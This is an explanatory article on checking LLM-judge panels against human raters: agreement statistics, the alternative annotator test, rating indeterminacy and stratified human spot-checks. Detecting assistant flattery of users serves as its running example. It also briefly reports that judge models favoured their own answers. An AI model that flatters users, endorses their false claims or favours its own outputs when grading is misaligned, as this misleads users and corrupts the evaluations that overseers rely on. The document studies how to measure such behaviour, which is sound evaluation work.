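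The panels still shared a bias. Each panel classified 75 of the 470 comments as judgments of value, compared with 51 when using the most common human label for each comment. Of 189 comments on papers' weaknesses, one was a judgment of value according to the human labels and 14 were according to the original panel. The panel's estimate for the weaknesses sections of the full dataset, 12.2%, may well be too high. A kappa close to the human level therefore didn't guarantee a reliable count.

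In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?*, Raina, Chalkidis and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to analyse free-speech cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three law students and three AI judges then rated how thorough each step of the analysis was. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.41 among the AI judges and 0.09 among the students. The AI judges' correlations with the students' average rating ranged from 0.16 to 0.33. The researchers conclude that the AI judges are reliable but not valid.

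The figures are not as bad as they look. The students' scores were within one point of each other 87% of the time, and alpha is low partly because most scores were near the top of the scale. Random differences between students also limit how well any judge could match their average. With alphas of 0.09 and 0.41, a judge that responded to the same qualities as the students would correlate with their average at only about 0.3. This estimate is rough because it treats alpha as a correlation, but it suggests that much of the apparent gap could be noise. All the students and judges also ranked the three tested prompts in the same order.

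### Studies in which models did about as well as people

Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026), in *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, repeated yes/no labelling tasks from 14 political-science studies. The three researchers and 13 models applied the same instructions to 100 texts per task, without discussion. On the seven tasks where the researchers agreed most, their average alpha with each other was 0.61, and 12 of the models had alphas with the researchers between 0.47 and 0.64. On the seven harder tasks, the researchers' alpha was 0.28, and the same 12 models had alphas with them between 0.29 and 0.44. These figures compare individual raters, so averaging ratings into a single reference doesn't inflate them.

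The models and researchers also had trouble with the same texts. On the easier tasks, when two researchers agreed about a text, the models matched the third about 89% of the time. When the two disagreed, the figure fell to 66%. On one task, clearer instructions raised the researchers' alpha from 0.27 to 0.64, and several models reached similar alphas with the researchers. Nakamura and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement comes from ambiguous texts and rules, and that human labels shouldn't automatically take precedence.

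Their results are evidence against the view that models simply misread what people understand. But the researchers had no training or practice on the tasks, so a trained team would probably have set a higher standard. Similar agreement also doesn't rule out a shared bias like the one in the peer-review study.

*What Users Cannot See* (Chi, Ganesan et al., 2026) studies something closer to flattery. GPT-5.6 Luna replied to people who had posted about their troubles on Reddit. Two other models rated how much each reply comforted the user and, separately, how much it endorsed the user's view of events. On endorsement, these two models had a kappa of 0.75 with each other, and 0.63 and 0.65 with the average ratings of two clinically trained raters. The clinical raters' kappa with each other was only 0.40.

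Chi and colleagues warn that the averaged reference favours the judges, so these figures don't show that the judges beat the experts. Adjusting for the averaging lowers the judges' agreement with a single expert to roughly 0.54. Given the other two figures, the highest agreement to expect is about 0.55, so the judges seem to have captured nearly everything the experts agreed on about endorsement. This is encouraging but far from certain, because it rests on 60 replies and two experts. The judges did less well on comforting, where they reached kappas of only 0.67 and 0.72 even with the averaged reference, compared with 0.80 between the experts.

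The psychosis-safety study, *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, found no sign that models agreed with each other more than with people. Two people rated 64 replies on seven yes/no criteria. Their kappa was 0.80, and they then settled their disagreements. Kappa against the resulting labels was 0.56 for Kimi, 0.68 for Qwen, 0.75 for Gemini and 0.74 for the majority vote of the three. Gemini agreed more with the human labels than with either of the other judges. However, the replies answered only 16 different messages, and the raters had guidance from clinicians but no clinical training.

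Judges that often disagree can still produce good labels. In *Composition, Not Conversation* (2026), eleven judges decided whether a model's final answer to a question about images meant the same as a reference answer. They were unanimous on only 27.8% of conversations, but their majority label matched the agreed human label on 96.0% of the 400 conversations that people checked, compared with 92.5% for the best single judge. Kappa was 0.92 between the majority and human labels, and 0.95 between the two human annotators. The judges' errors evidently differed enough for voting to remove most of them.

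### Rubrics on which consensus has and hasn't tracked people

These studies used different models, people and items, so comparing kappas between them is risky. Comparing rubrics within one study is safer.

In the psychosis study, the majority vote had a kappa of 0.97 with the human labels on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help. A rater can settle that by looking for the suggestion. Kappa was 0.34 on whether the reply encouraged or embellished a delusion. Raters had to decide what counts as embellishment, and the study suggests that this criterion was too abstract.

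Models and people also agree less when the rating options are finely graded. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority*, raters decided whether a model maintained, modified, replaced or abandoned a claim after a user disagreed. Kappa was 0.52 between the judge and an annotator and 0.54 between two annotators, which suggests that the question was equally hard for the judge and the people. But when both annotators agreed, the judge matched them only 44.9% of the time, so it was also unreliable on cases that people found clear. When the researchers reduced the four options to keeping or dropping the claim, the match rate rose to 85.2%.

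A model that labels a text well can also be poor at predicting people's reactions to it. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), GPT-5.1 identified the persuasion strategies in arguments about as consistently as two human annotators did. But when eight models judged whether an argument would change a belief, they agreed with each other substantially more than with people.

Consensus among models has matched human ratings best when the rubric supplies a correct answer or names something visible in the text. Judges can also agree well with people when applying specific rules. In *EUDAIMONIA*, the judge and individual annotators agreed on whether a reply broke a given rule with a kappa of 0.71, within 0.05 of the annotators' kappa with each other. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas of 0.77 to 0.84 between its judges and the combined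 labels of five experts on three scientific criteria, within the range of agreement between experts. Consensus has been less dependable when raters had to weigh cultural expectations, infer a person's unstated reasoning or recognise that the evidence was insufficient.

Flattery involves both kinds of question, since raters can often check whether an answer endorses a false claim, but whether it praises a poem too much is a matter of taste. A developer could ask separately about warmth, agreement with the user's claims and unearned praise, then measure all three kinds of rater agreement on each. If the model judges confuse politeness with flattery, they should agree poorly with people about false claims and unearned praise, even if they agree well about warmth.

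## What to compare a panel with when people disagree

Suppose five people read an answer that calls a user's first poem "a lovely, honest piece of work". Three say it flatters the user and two say it doesn't. The developer needs a human reference to compare with the panel's label, and the best choice depends on why the five disagreed.

### Four causes of disagreement

Some raters carelessly skim the answer or click the wrong button. Different raters' mistakes of this kind are mostly unrelated, so a majority vote removes most of them.

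A vote works badly when the rubric is unclear. One person may count praise as flattery only if the poem is bad, while another counts any praise the user didn't ask for. The majority label then records whichever reading was more popular. An unclear rule caused most of the examiners' disagreement in the Thai bar exam study. It is better to ask people for their reasons, decide on the rule and then relabel, which produces an *adjudicated* label. The developer should also keep the original labels, because people sometimes give in during discussion without being persuaded.

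Other disagreements arise because raters lack expertise. If an assistant calls a user's plan to stop taking a medicine "well thought out", most people can't tell whether the praise is deserved. If they share a misconception, adding more raters like them only makes the wrong majority larger, so the panel should be compared with experts' ratings.

Finally, more than one label may be defensible, as with the poem. The best reference is then the full distribution, meaning the share of people who chose each label. Suppose 95% of people label one answer flattering and 55% label another flattering. The majority label is "flattering" for both, so a judge that labels both "not flattering" is counted as making two equal mistakes, even though 45% of people chose the same label for the second answer. Comparing the share of judges that choose "flattering" with the share of people who do avoids this problem.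 Three judges voting once each can only produce shares of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so the developer may need to run each judge several times.

| Cause | What a second look would show | Suitable reference |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | People correct their own labels | Majority label |
| Unclear rubric | People explain their labels with different rules | Adjudicated label |
| Missing expertise | Experts agree where other people don't | Expert label |
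| Several defensible answers | Informed people still differ under a clear rubric | Full distribution |

The right comparison also depends on what the labels are for. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes projects that need one label per item, for which only the signal that people share is useful, from projects that study the disagreement itself. A project that publishes a flattery rate is the first kind. A study of how teenagers and their parents see the same answers is the second kind, and using majority labels would erase the differences it is meant to measure.

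### The alternative annotator test

Choosing a reference doesn't settle how closely a judge has to match it. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, set the standard by how well people agree with each other. Their test needs at least three people and usually 50 to 100 items. The judge can be one model or a panel whose combined label counts as a single rating. The test has four steps:

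1. Leave one person out. For each item, find the share of the remaining people whose label the judge matches, and the share whose label the left-out person matches.
2. Count the items on which the judge is closer to the remaining people and those on which the left-out person is closer.
3. Allow for cost. Subtract the judge's count from the person's and divide by the number of items. The judge wins against that person if the result is below a chosen allowance by more than chance would explain.
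4. Repeat this for every person, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the people.

The suggested allowance is 0.1 for crowd-workers, 0.15 for skilled annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most.

Suppose Ruth, Sam and Joan label 100 answers for flattery. They all agree on 76, and the judge disagrees with them on 12 of these. Ruth disagrees with the other two people on 14 answers, and the judge agrees with those two on 11 of them. Sam is the odd one out on eight answers, and the judge agrees with the other two people on seven. Joan is the odd one out on two, and the judge agrees with the other two people on both.

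With Ruth left out, the judge is closer than she is to Sam and Joan on the 11 answers where it matched both of them and she did not. Ruth is closer on the 12 where the judge differed from all three people. The other 77 are ties, including every answer on which Sam and Joan disagree, since any yes/no label then matches exactly one of them.

| Person left out | Judge closer | Person closer | Difference | Win at 0.1? | Win at 0.15? | Win at 0.2? |
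|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 11 | 12 | 0.01 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sam | 7 | 12 | 0.05 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Joan | 2 | 12 | 0.10 | No | No | Yes |

On the same labels, the judge passes if the three people are skilled annotators or experts and fails if they are crowd-workers. "Winning" also overstates the result, because each person was closer to the other two more often than the judge was. A pass means only that the judge is unlikely to be worse by more than the allowance. The allowance makes it easiest to pass against experts, whose tasks may be the ones where mistakes do the most harm.

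Calderon and colleagues tried six models on ten datasets. On nine of them, at least one model passed the test with at least one prompting method. The exception was a sample of MT-Bench, which had only 120 comparisons with about two human votes each, so the test had little chance of detecting a good judge. Combining models and prompts by majority vote did no better than giving a single model four labelled examples.

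Results also varied between questions about the same items. All the models that could read images passed when rating the colour of skin lesions but struggled with their shape. When rating replies to queer teenagers, every model passed for sensitivity, but all failed on the same four of the other nine criteria, which often required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. A developer whose rubric has several questions should therefore test each question separately.

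The test requires the same people to label all the items, which is rare in crowdsourced datasets. Omar and colleagues, who include all three inventors of the original test, removed this requirement. Their version repeatedly draws a few human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's label, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after the replacement. By default, disagreement (1 minus alpha) may grow by at most a tenth. If alpha is 0.60 with only human labels, it has to stay above 0.56 after the replacement.

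Across 18 models and 20 datasets, judges passed the test in 35% of 201 combinations, and in 47% when each used its best prompt. The 47% is probably a little too high, since it takes the best of several attempts. Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when the alpha among the human raters is at least 0.2, because below that the raters may have no shared signal to preserve.

### When two labels are acceptable

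Both tests treat each person's label as that person's whole opinion, but someone may think yes and no are both reasonable. *A Framework for Evaluating LLMs Under Task Indeterminacy* gives two reasons a question might have no single correct answer. It can be ambiguous because context is missing, for example if nobody knows whether the poet asked for encouragement. It can also be vague because a concept is poorly defined, for example if the rubric doesn't say how much praise is too much.

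In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when raters have to choose one label even if more than one applies. Suppose half of raters label an answer as flattery and half don't. The two halves may firmly disagree, or everyone may find both labels acceptable and pick one arbitrarily. Guerdan and colleagues prove that even the full distribution of labels can't distinguish these cases unless the instructions tell raters what to do when both labels apply.

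This can lead a developer to select the wrong judge. Suppose people consider 30 of 100 answers clearly flattering, 30 clearly honest and 40 open to either label, but call all 40 honest when they have to choose. One judge agrees that either label fits those 40 but calls them flattering when it has to choose. Another judge considers them clearly honest. The first judge matches people's forced choices on 60 answers and the second on all 100, so the developer picks the second.

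But suppose the developer wants to hide every answer that could reasonably count as flattery. If the developer asks for all acceptable labels instead of one, the first judge accepts "flattering" for the same 70 answers as people do, and the second for only 30.

Guerdan and colleagues report a similar reversal for judges of toxic online comments. When the judges were scored against raters' forced choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first of eight models and Mistral Small seventh. When they were scored against all the labels raters would accept, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions about which comments to filter were 30% less consistent with people's. The conference version of *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* covers nine models and reports a loss of up to 31% from choosing the wrong judge.

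However, the researchers had only people's forced choices, not all the labels each person would accept. They simulated the missing opinions by assuming different probabilities that someone who chose one label would also have accepted the other. They took the range of probabilities from the judges, which varied widely. On the fluency of summaries, the probability that a judge choosing a negative label would also accept a positive one ranged from 0.10 to 0.53. The reversal shows that the usual method can fail badly, but not how often it does with real people.

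The simplest remedy is to add a "maybe" option and instruct people to use it whenever both labels are reasonable. A developer that already has forced choices can ask people to label a small subset both with and without the "maybe" option. In the simulations, 100 such items were enough to choose judges almost as well as with complete data.

### Items on which people agree and items on which they split

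An overall agreement figure mixes easy items with disputed ones. He, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *When Agreement Hides Disagreement*, separated the two in three software datasets. In one, six people rated 400 commit messages, the notes programmers attach to code changes, from 0 to 4 on how well each explained the reason for the change.

The table gives Krippendorff's alpha between GPT-4 and the median human rating. For comparison, it also gives the alpha between a held-out person and the median rating of the other five, which is a version of the matched reference.

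| How far apart the six ratings were | Share of messages | Among the six people | Held-out person | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 21% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.58 |
| One point | 29% | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.76 |
| Two points or more | 50% | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| All messages | 100% | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.75 |

On the disputed messages, GPT-4 reaches 0.63 and a held-out person reaches 0.57, a difference that could easily be chance. GPT-4 seems far better than people if the developer instead compares its 0.63 with the 0.40 among the six. GPT-4's clearest shortfall was on the messages that all six people rated identically.

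The 1.00 for those messages is automatic, because the researchers chose them for having identical ratings. When they grouped messages by the other five people's ratings instead, the held-out person's alpha fell to 0.76, though GPT-4's was still significantly lower.

Choosing items by disagreement causes the opposite problem. Three people rated whether summaries of computer code covered the important content. On the few Java summaries that all three scored differently, alpha was 0.02 for a held-out person and 0.45 for GPT-4 Turbo with the median rating. The human figure was bound to be low because those summaries were selected for human disagreement.

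He and colleagues checked this by putting a person in the judge's place and selecting the summaries on which the other two people disagreed. That person also seemed to beat the other two, by 0.48, while GPT-4 Turbo's lead on the same summaries was only 0.26. A lead on disputed items is therefore poor evidence that a model judges them better than people do.

Over all items, the judge that had done best in each original study scored below the held-out person on every criterion, though the gap for code readability could be due to chance. Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 did not do consistently better. Combining ratings helped most for readability, where two methods that pool several ratings from the small model GPT-5.4-mini had alphas of 0.52 and 0.46, compared with 0.40 for a held-out person. Newer models such as GPT-6, which He and colleagues didn't test, may do better.

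They also propose a single score that gives disputed items less weight. A rater who scores at random gets 0, and one whose ratings are as close to people's as people's are to each other gets 1. An item's weight is how much closer people's ratings are to each other than random ratings would be to them. If three people score an item 1, 3 and 5, their scores are further apart than random scoring would put them, so the item gets no weight. The disputed half of the commit messages contributes only 17% of the total.

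They recommend keeping human review for disputed items. A developer can't identify these from the panel's votes alone, although split votes offer some guidance.

### Judges within the human range

Many studies accept an AI judge if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, single AI judges answered three questions about formulas that other models had proposed. Five researchers with scientific training answered the same questions without seeing the judges' labels.

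| Question | Kappa, judge with the experts' combined label | Average kappa between two experts | Range over the ten pairs of experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does a formula written from memory match the published one? | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.62 to 0.88 |
| Does the formula meet the scientific requirements? | 0.82 | 0.87 | 0.82 to 0.91 |
| How much of a hidden equation did the model recover? | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.74 to 0.90 |

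All three judges fall within the experts' range, but this standard is easy to meet, because a judge needs to agree only as well as the worst-matched pair of experts. The comparison also favours the judges because it uses the experts' combined label, and even so the judge of scientific requirements is at the bottom of the range. Comparing the judges with individual experts is fairer, and those kappas ran from 0.66 to 0.88, which is still good. The questions were also unusually well defined, since the raters had a correct formula to compare with for two of them and a checklist for the third.

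A judge can also agree with people more than people agree with each other. Han and colleagues added each of 54 models to a group of three human raters and checked whether its average kappa differed notably from theirs. Four models exceeded the human average by more than one standard deviation. They say this could mean that those judges are more reliable or that they oversimplify. The difference may be too small to mean either, since the highest kappa was 0.813 and the human average was 0.801.

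### Whether human labels should be the standard

Omar and colleagues argue that human judgment defines the correct label when there is nothing else to check it against. Nakamura and colleagues don't think human labels should automatically take precedence. Which view is right depends largely on the question.

When a question has a checkable answer, people can get it wrong. Suppose a physicist makes a sign error in a long calculation and a model gets the right answer. A developer who assumes the physicist's solution is correct will mark the model wrong.

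The alternative annotator test has the same weakness. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for labels such as yes and no, a judge that always predicts the majority vote gets a perfect score. In the example with Ruth, Sam and Joan, the judge disagreed with all three on 12 answers. If those answers endorsed a false claim that only the judge recognised as false, the test would still count all 12 against it. When a question has a factual answer, the developer should look it up, at least for items where the panel and the people disagree.

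In one of its two settings, the law-discovery benchmark lets a model score higher than the best human work, because it scores a proposed formula by how well it predicts data the model hasn't seen. The best published formula scores 50, and a perfect one scores 100. GPT-6 averaged 51.3, which would have been impossible if the benchmark had treated the published formulas as the correct answers.

If the developer wants to know how a user experienced a reply, such as whether it comforted them, the user's own rating is what the developer is trying to measure, and a panel that disagrees with it has predicted wrongly. An annotator who reads a stranger's conversation is also predicting how the stranger felt, and may do it no better than a model.

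Flattery raises both kinds of question. Users can report whether an answer made them feel good about their business plan, but they are poor judges of whether the praise was deserved, because people who believe a compliment are unlikely to call it flattery. The developer would do better to ask someone who knows the business. There may be no single answer to whether the tone was too warm, in which case the best reference is the full distribution of people's ratings.

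The result also depends on which people the panel is compared with. If 90% of raters find a reply friendly and 10% find it patronising, a panel that always sides with the 90% will score very well. That score doesn't show whether the 10% are a random mix of raters or most of the older users. Omar and colleagues warn that a judge can pass their test while disagreeing with a smaller group, and they suggest running the test separately for each group that matters.

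## How to design a human spot-check

In a spot-check, people rate a sample of items so that the developer can estimate how often the panel's labels are wrong. Suppose the three judges have labelled 10,000 answers, and the developer will use the labels as an answer key for testing flattery detectors only if a spot-check rules out an error rate above 10%. Setting this limit before anyone rates an answer makes a bad result harder to explain away. The limit also determines how many answers people have to check.

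The developer needs different samples for other decisions. To publish a flattery rate, it has to estimate false alarms and missed flattery separately, because the two errors partly cancel in the measured rate. To compare six assistants, it needs the AI rater's error rate on each assistant's outputs.

### Who rates, and how many people per answer

The raters should come from whichever group the developer has chosen as its human reference, such as financial advisers for praise of investment plans. They shouldn't all be people who wrote the rubric. Those people know what they meant, so their ratings can't show whether the rubric is clear to anyone else, and they may hope that the panel passes. In *Beyond Third-Person Audits* (2026), a study of bias in chatbots' answers, four of the five people who checked the judge's scores had co-written the paper. The fifth agreed with them at least as well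 as they agreed with each other, which is reassuring, although one outsider is a very small test.

Using one rater per answer lets the developer check the most answers, but the rater's mistakes look like panel errors. Suppose the panel mislabels 4% of unanimous answers and a careful person independently mislabels 3%. They will disagree on 6.8% of these answers, so the panel will seem to make about 70% more errors than it does. If two people rate every answer and a third equally careful person settles their disagreements, only about 0.3% of the final human labels will be wrong.

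A second person should rate all the sampled answers, or a random share of them, not just those on which the first rater disagrees with the panel. Rechecking only the disagreements saves money, but every correction then favours the panel, because nobody looks again at answers on which the rater and the panel made the same mistake. Like the raters, whoever settles the disagreements shouldn't know the panel's label.

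### Hiding the panel's votes

People who see an AI label tend to adopt it. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, had 410 crowdworkers label excerpts from community conversations. In the main experiment, five workers read each of 200 excerpts about health and vaccines, and a majority vote decided which of 20 themes applied. Some workers saw themes suggested by GPT-4 and others worked unaided.

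Majorities of workers who couldn't see GPT-4's suggestions chose 40% of the themes it had suggested. That rose to between 81% and 87% when workers could see the suggestions, and telling them that the suggestions came from an AI made little difference. The number of excerpts assigned one theme, basing decisions on data, rose from 4 to 19. Workers felt more confident with suggestions but were no faster.

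A spot-check can't measure how often a panel is right if the human raters have copied the panel's labels. GPT-4's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and wrongly added themes, was 0.47 against labels from unaided people and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions, although GPT-4's own labels were the same in both comparisons. The task was subjective and unaided workers often disagreed, so experts answering clearer questions might be less influenced. Some of the suggestions may also have been right.

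Raters can still benefit from a model's help after they have recorded their own labels. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), which labels what people's remarks reveal about them, showed annotators the model's labels only at that point. Those labels included some cases the annotators had missed, such as an Italian remark that something didn't look vegetarian. A developer who does this should keep the human labels from both before and after raters see the model's, and measure agreement on the first set.

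The developer should also hide which assistant wrote each answer, which may mean editing answers in which an assistant names itself. Unanimous and split answers should be shuffled into one list so that raters can't infer from the grouping whether the judges disagreed. Raters should otherwise use the same rubric and material as the judges, and no AI tools. To check 60 of a judge's verdicts in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), two people assessed the same cases without seeing the verdicts. The researchers had to flag one case because a rater had used outside AI help.

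### Answers that people can't decide

Raters need a "cannot tell" option for the same reason judges do. In the 60-case check, they could choose "correct", "incorrect" or "ambiguous". The developer then has to decide how to count the ambiguous ratings, and excluding them is a poor choice because they are usually the hardest cases. *Agentic Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Auditable Commercial Registry Analysis* (2026) excluded them when it compared a judge with manual labels on 40 answers, so its agreement figures cover only the answers the rater felt able to grade.

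The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) warns that discarding unclear test results is likely to bias the estimates. One option it gives is to calculate the estimates twice, counting the unclear results first as positive and then as negative. A developer can do something similar with unclear human ratings. If people check 225 answers, find nine wrong labels and can't decide on six, the error rate is between 4.0% and 6.7%. If that range is too wide to base a decision on, the rubric probably needs work.

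### Which answers to check

The judges are unanimous on 8,800 of the 10,000 answers and split on 1,200. Suppose 4% of the unanimous labels and 35% of the split ones are wrong, although the developer doesn't know this. Then 352 unanimous labels and 420 split ones are wrong, a total of 772, or 7.7% of all labels.

Errors are easiest to find among the answers on which the judges disagree. But if people review only those 1,200 answers, even correcting every error there leaves 352 of the 772 errors in place, because all three judges share them.

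The developer therefore has to sample both groups. The table compares ways of allocating 300 checks by the standard error each produces, which is roughly how far the estimated error rate typically is from the true rate.

| Design | Unanimous answers checked | Split answers checked | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of all answers | About 264 | About 36 | 1.54 |
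| Same shares as in the dataset | 264 | 36 | 1.43 |
| Equal numbers | 150 | 150 | 1.48 |
| Best allocation | 225 | 75 | 1.33 |
| Nearly all split | 20 | 280 | 3.87 |

For the designs that sample the groups separately, the calculation is

standard error = √(0.88² × 0.04 × 0.96 / unanimous checks + 0.12² × 0.35 × 0.65 / split checks)

The squared numbers are the groups' shares of the dataset. The unanimous group has few errors but makes up 88% of the answers, so uncertainty about it matters most. In the last design, each checked unanimous answer stands for 440 others, so finding one more or one fewer error among them changes the estimated total by 440.

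The best allocation, named after the statistician Jerzy Neyman, gives each group checks in proportion to its size multiplied by √(e(1 − e)), where e is its error rate. This works out to 8,800 × 0.196 for the unanimous answers and 1,200 × 0.477 for the split ones, or about three checks of unanimous answers for every check of a split one. The developer doesn't know the error rates yet, but a pilot of about 30 answers per group gives a rough estimate, and small departures from the best allocation reduce precision only slightly.

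Checking equal numbers from every group can do much worse than it does here. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, grouped GPT-5.5's answers to multiple-choice questions by the model's stated confidence. They knew the correct answers, so they could simulate thousands of partial checks and see how far each estimate of GPT-5.5's accuracy was off. With 200 checks, the typical error was 4.56 points with equal numbers from every group, 2.46 with numbers proportional to group size and 2.41 with the best allocation. A plain random sample would have been off by about 2.8 points, so equal numbers were worse than not grouping at all. Most answers were in a few large groups, but equal allocation put many of the checks in tiny ones.

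### Weighting the results

If the developer checks a larger share of one group than of the other, it can't simply add up the errors. Suppose people find nine wrong labels among 225 unanimous answers and 26 among 75 split ones. That is 35 in 300, or 11.7%, which is far too high because split answers make up a quarter of the sample but only 12% of the dataset. The correct estimate weights each group by its share of the dataset:

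0.88 × 9/225 + 0.12 × 26/75 = 3.5% + 4.2% = 7.7%

Equivalently, each checked unanimous answer represents 8,800/225, or about 39 answers, and each checked split answer represents 1,200/75, or 16. The nine errors among the unanimous answers then represent 352 wrong labels, and the 26 among the split answers represent 416. The same weights apply to any other figure the developer calculates from the sample, including raw agreement and kappa.

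### The same mistake in medical testing

Doctors often perform a biopsy only if a scan looks abnormal. Researchers who then judge the scan by the biopsied patients alone get a distorted result, which they call *verification bias*. Cronin and Vickers (2008), in *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate*, give an invented example with 500 patients:

| Scan | Patients | Biopsied | Disease found | Estimated disease in the whole group |
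|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

Among biopsied patients, the scan caught 50 of 55 cases, or 91%. But doctors biopsied only a tenth of the patients with normal scans, so the five missed cases represent about 50. The scan's true detection rate is about 67 of 117, or 57%.

Begg and Greenes published this correction in 1983. It uses the same weighting as the flattery example and assumes that the biopsied patients in each row resemble the others in that row. That assumption is doubtful when patients and doctors decide who has a biopsy, but a developer can guarantee that it holds on average by randomly choosing which answers to check within each group.

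Reviewing only split answers is even closer to a medical method called *discrepant analysis*, in which researchers compare a new test with an existing one, use a third test only on samples where the two disagree, and assume both are right wherever they agree. The FDA knows of no valid way to estimate accuracy from the disagreements alone, even if the third test is the best available, because two tests can agree and both be wrong. In the flattery example, a developer who corrected all 1,200 split labels and assumed the rest were right would report no remaining errors, even though 352 labels were still wrong.

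Researchers can still retest disagreements if they don't treat the results as a measure of accuracy. In *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel*, a third test agreed with the new system on 55 of 86 disagreements and with the older method on 31. The researchers reported these counts but didn't change any result because of them.

The FDA's guidance also describes a design that works, which is to apply the best test to all the disagreements and a random sample of the agreements. A developer with enough money could have people correct all 1,200 split labels and check 225 unanimous ones. This would remove 420 errors and let the developer estimate the share of labels still wrong, with a standard error of about 1.15 percentage points.

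### How many checks are enough

With 225 unanimous and 75 split checks, the estimate of 7.7% has a 95% interval from about 5.1% to 10.3%. The developer wanted to rule out anything above 10%, so 300 checks aren't quite enough. If the estimate stayed at 7.7%, about 390 checks would be enough.

The developer can't simply keep adding checks until the interval drops below 10%, because each extra look is another chance for that to happen by luck. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing*, construct intervals that remain valid however often someone looks. Their method also selects items to check as the audit proceeds, favouring those whose human label seems hard to predict. Every item must have some chance of selection, and each checked item is weighted by the inverse of that chance, so an item with a 1 in 10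 chance counts as ten.

On comparisons from Chatbot Arena, the method needed about 870 human labels on average to reach an interval ten points wide, while the best alternative needed about 1,100. An ordinary 95% interval of that width needs at most about 385 randomly chosen labels. A developer who can fix the number of checks in advance will therefore usually need fewer labels than one who wants to be able to stop at any time.

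A spot-check that finds no errors can still miss some. If a share p of the labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random checks is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. This is the *rule of three*. Finding no errors in 200 checks still allows an error rate of about 1.5%, or about 132 wrong labels among the 8,800 unanimous answers.

Careful blinding doesn't make up for a small sample. In *Tiny Moves*, Dobrowolska, Hintzen and colleagues (2026) used a judge to decide whether AI systems had repaired errors planted in descriptions of biological processes. Two experts worked from the same prompt as the judge and saw neither its verdicts nor each other's. The judge matched one expert on all 20 cases, but that result is still compatible with an error rate of about 14%. The researchers call this a sanity check, not a precise estimate.

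A second check in *Tiny Moves* covered a harder task and found much lower agreement. The judge had to decide whether a description contained each step of a known process, including the right molecules. Krippendorff's alpha between the judge and individual experts ranged from 0.35 to 0.70, depending on the question. The 27 steps came from only five processes, so these estimates are even less precise than they would be with 27 independent steps.

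### Rare labels and separate assistants

A sample that is large enough to estimate the overall error rate can be far too small to estimate the error rate for a rare label. Suppose the panel marks only 200 of 10,000 answers as flattery. A random sample of 300 answers will contain about six of them. The developer should instead sample the two groups separately, perhaps checking 100 answers marked as flattery and 200 that were not.

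If 80 of the 100 yes labels are right, the panel has correctly marked about 160 answers. The number it missed is much harder to estimate, because each checked no label represents 49 answers:

| Flattering answers found among 200 no labels | Estimated number missed | Estimated share of flattery that the panel caught |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 1 | 49 | 77% |
| 2 | 98 | 62% |
| 3 | 147 | 52% |

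Cronin and Vickers found the same instability in medical studies. In their example, changing the number of missed cases among the biopsied patients from two to one raises the scan's estimated detection rate from 77% to 87%. Weighting removes the bias but doesn't add information to the sample. To get more information, the developer can check more "no" labels, especially those with one dissenting vote or a high score from a simple detector, as long as every "no" label has some chance of selection and the weights account for differences in that chance.

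The direction of the errors matters as well as their number. In the 60-case check, the judge was wrong ten times, and each time it had rejected a correct answer, usually because the answer used different wording, another name for the same thing or an equivalent unit. The 83% agreement rate doesn't show this bias toward strictness.

Comparing assistants also takes more checks. If the developer divides a random sample of 300 answers equally among six assistants, each gets 50, and the standard error for one assistant's error rate is about 3.8 points. To measure each assistant's rate as precisely as the overall rate, people would have to check 300 answers per assistant, or 1,800 in total.

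A single overall rate can be misleading because judges can make different errors on different assistants' answers. *Composition, Not Conversation* had eleven models grade one another's answers about images. After adjusting for each model's quality and each judge's leniency, every model favoured its own answers, by 2.6 points on average and by 12.9 for the smallest model. The human check in *Beyond Third-Person Audits* used only answers from GPT-4o mini, so its results may not apply to other models' answers.

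A spot-check should also cover different kinds of request. *SciIntBench* sampled 200 responses for each of five ways of phrasing a request. Both the human annotators and the judges had the most trouble with covert requests, which a check of only ordinary requests would not have revealed.

### Keeping tuning items out of the check

The developer probably compared the panel's labels with human ones while writing the rubric and choosing the judges, and made changes wherever the two differed. The answers used in those comparisons can't be part of the spot-check, because the developer has already fitted the panel to them.

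Choosing the best of several versions causes the same problem, even if nobody edits the rubric in response to particular answers. Suppose the developer tests ten rubrics on the same 100 answers, and each has a true accuracy of 90%. If their results vary independently, the best will score about 95% by luck. Real rubrics share many errors, so the exaggeration is usually smaller, but the developer can measure it only on new answers. The developer should therefore exclude the tuning answers before drawing the check sample.

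### A check of eleven judges on 400 conversations

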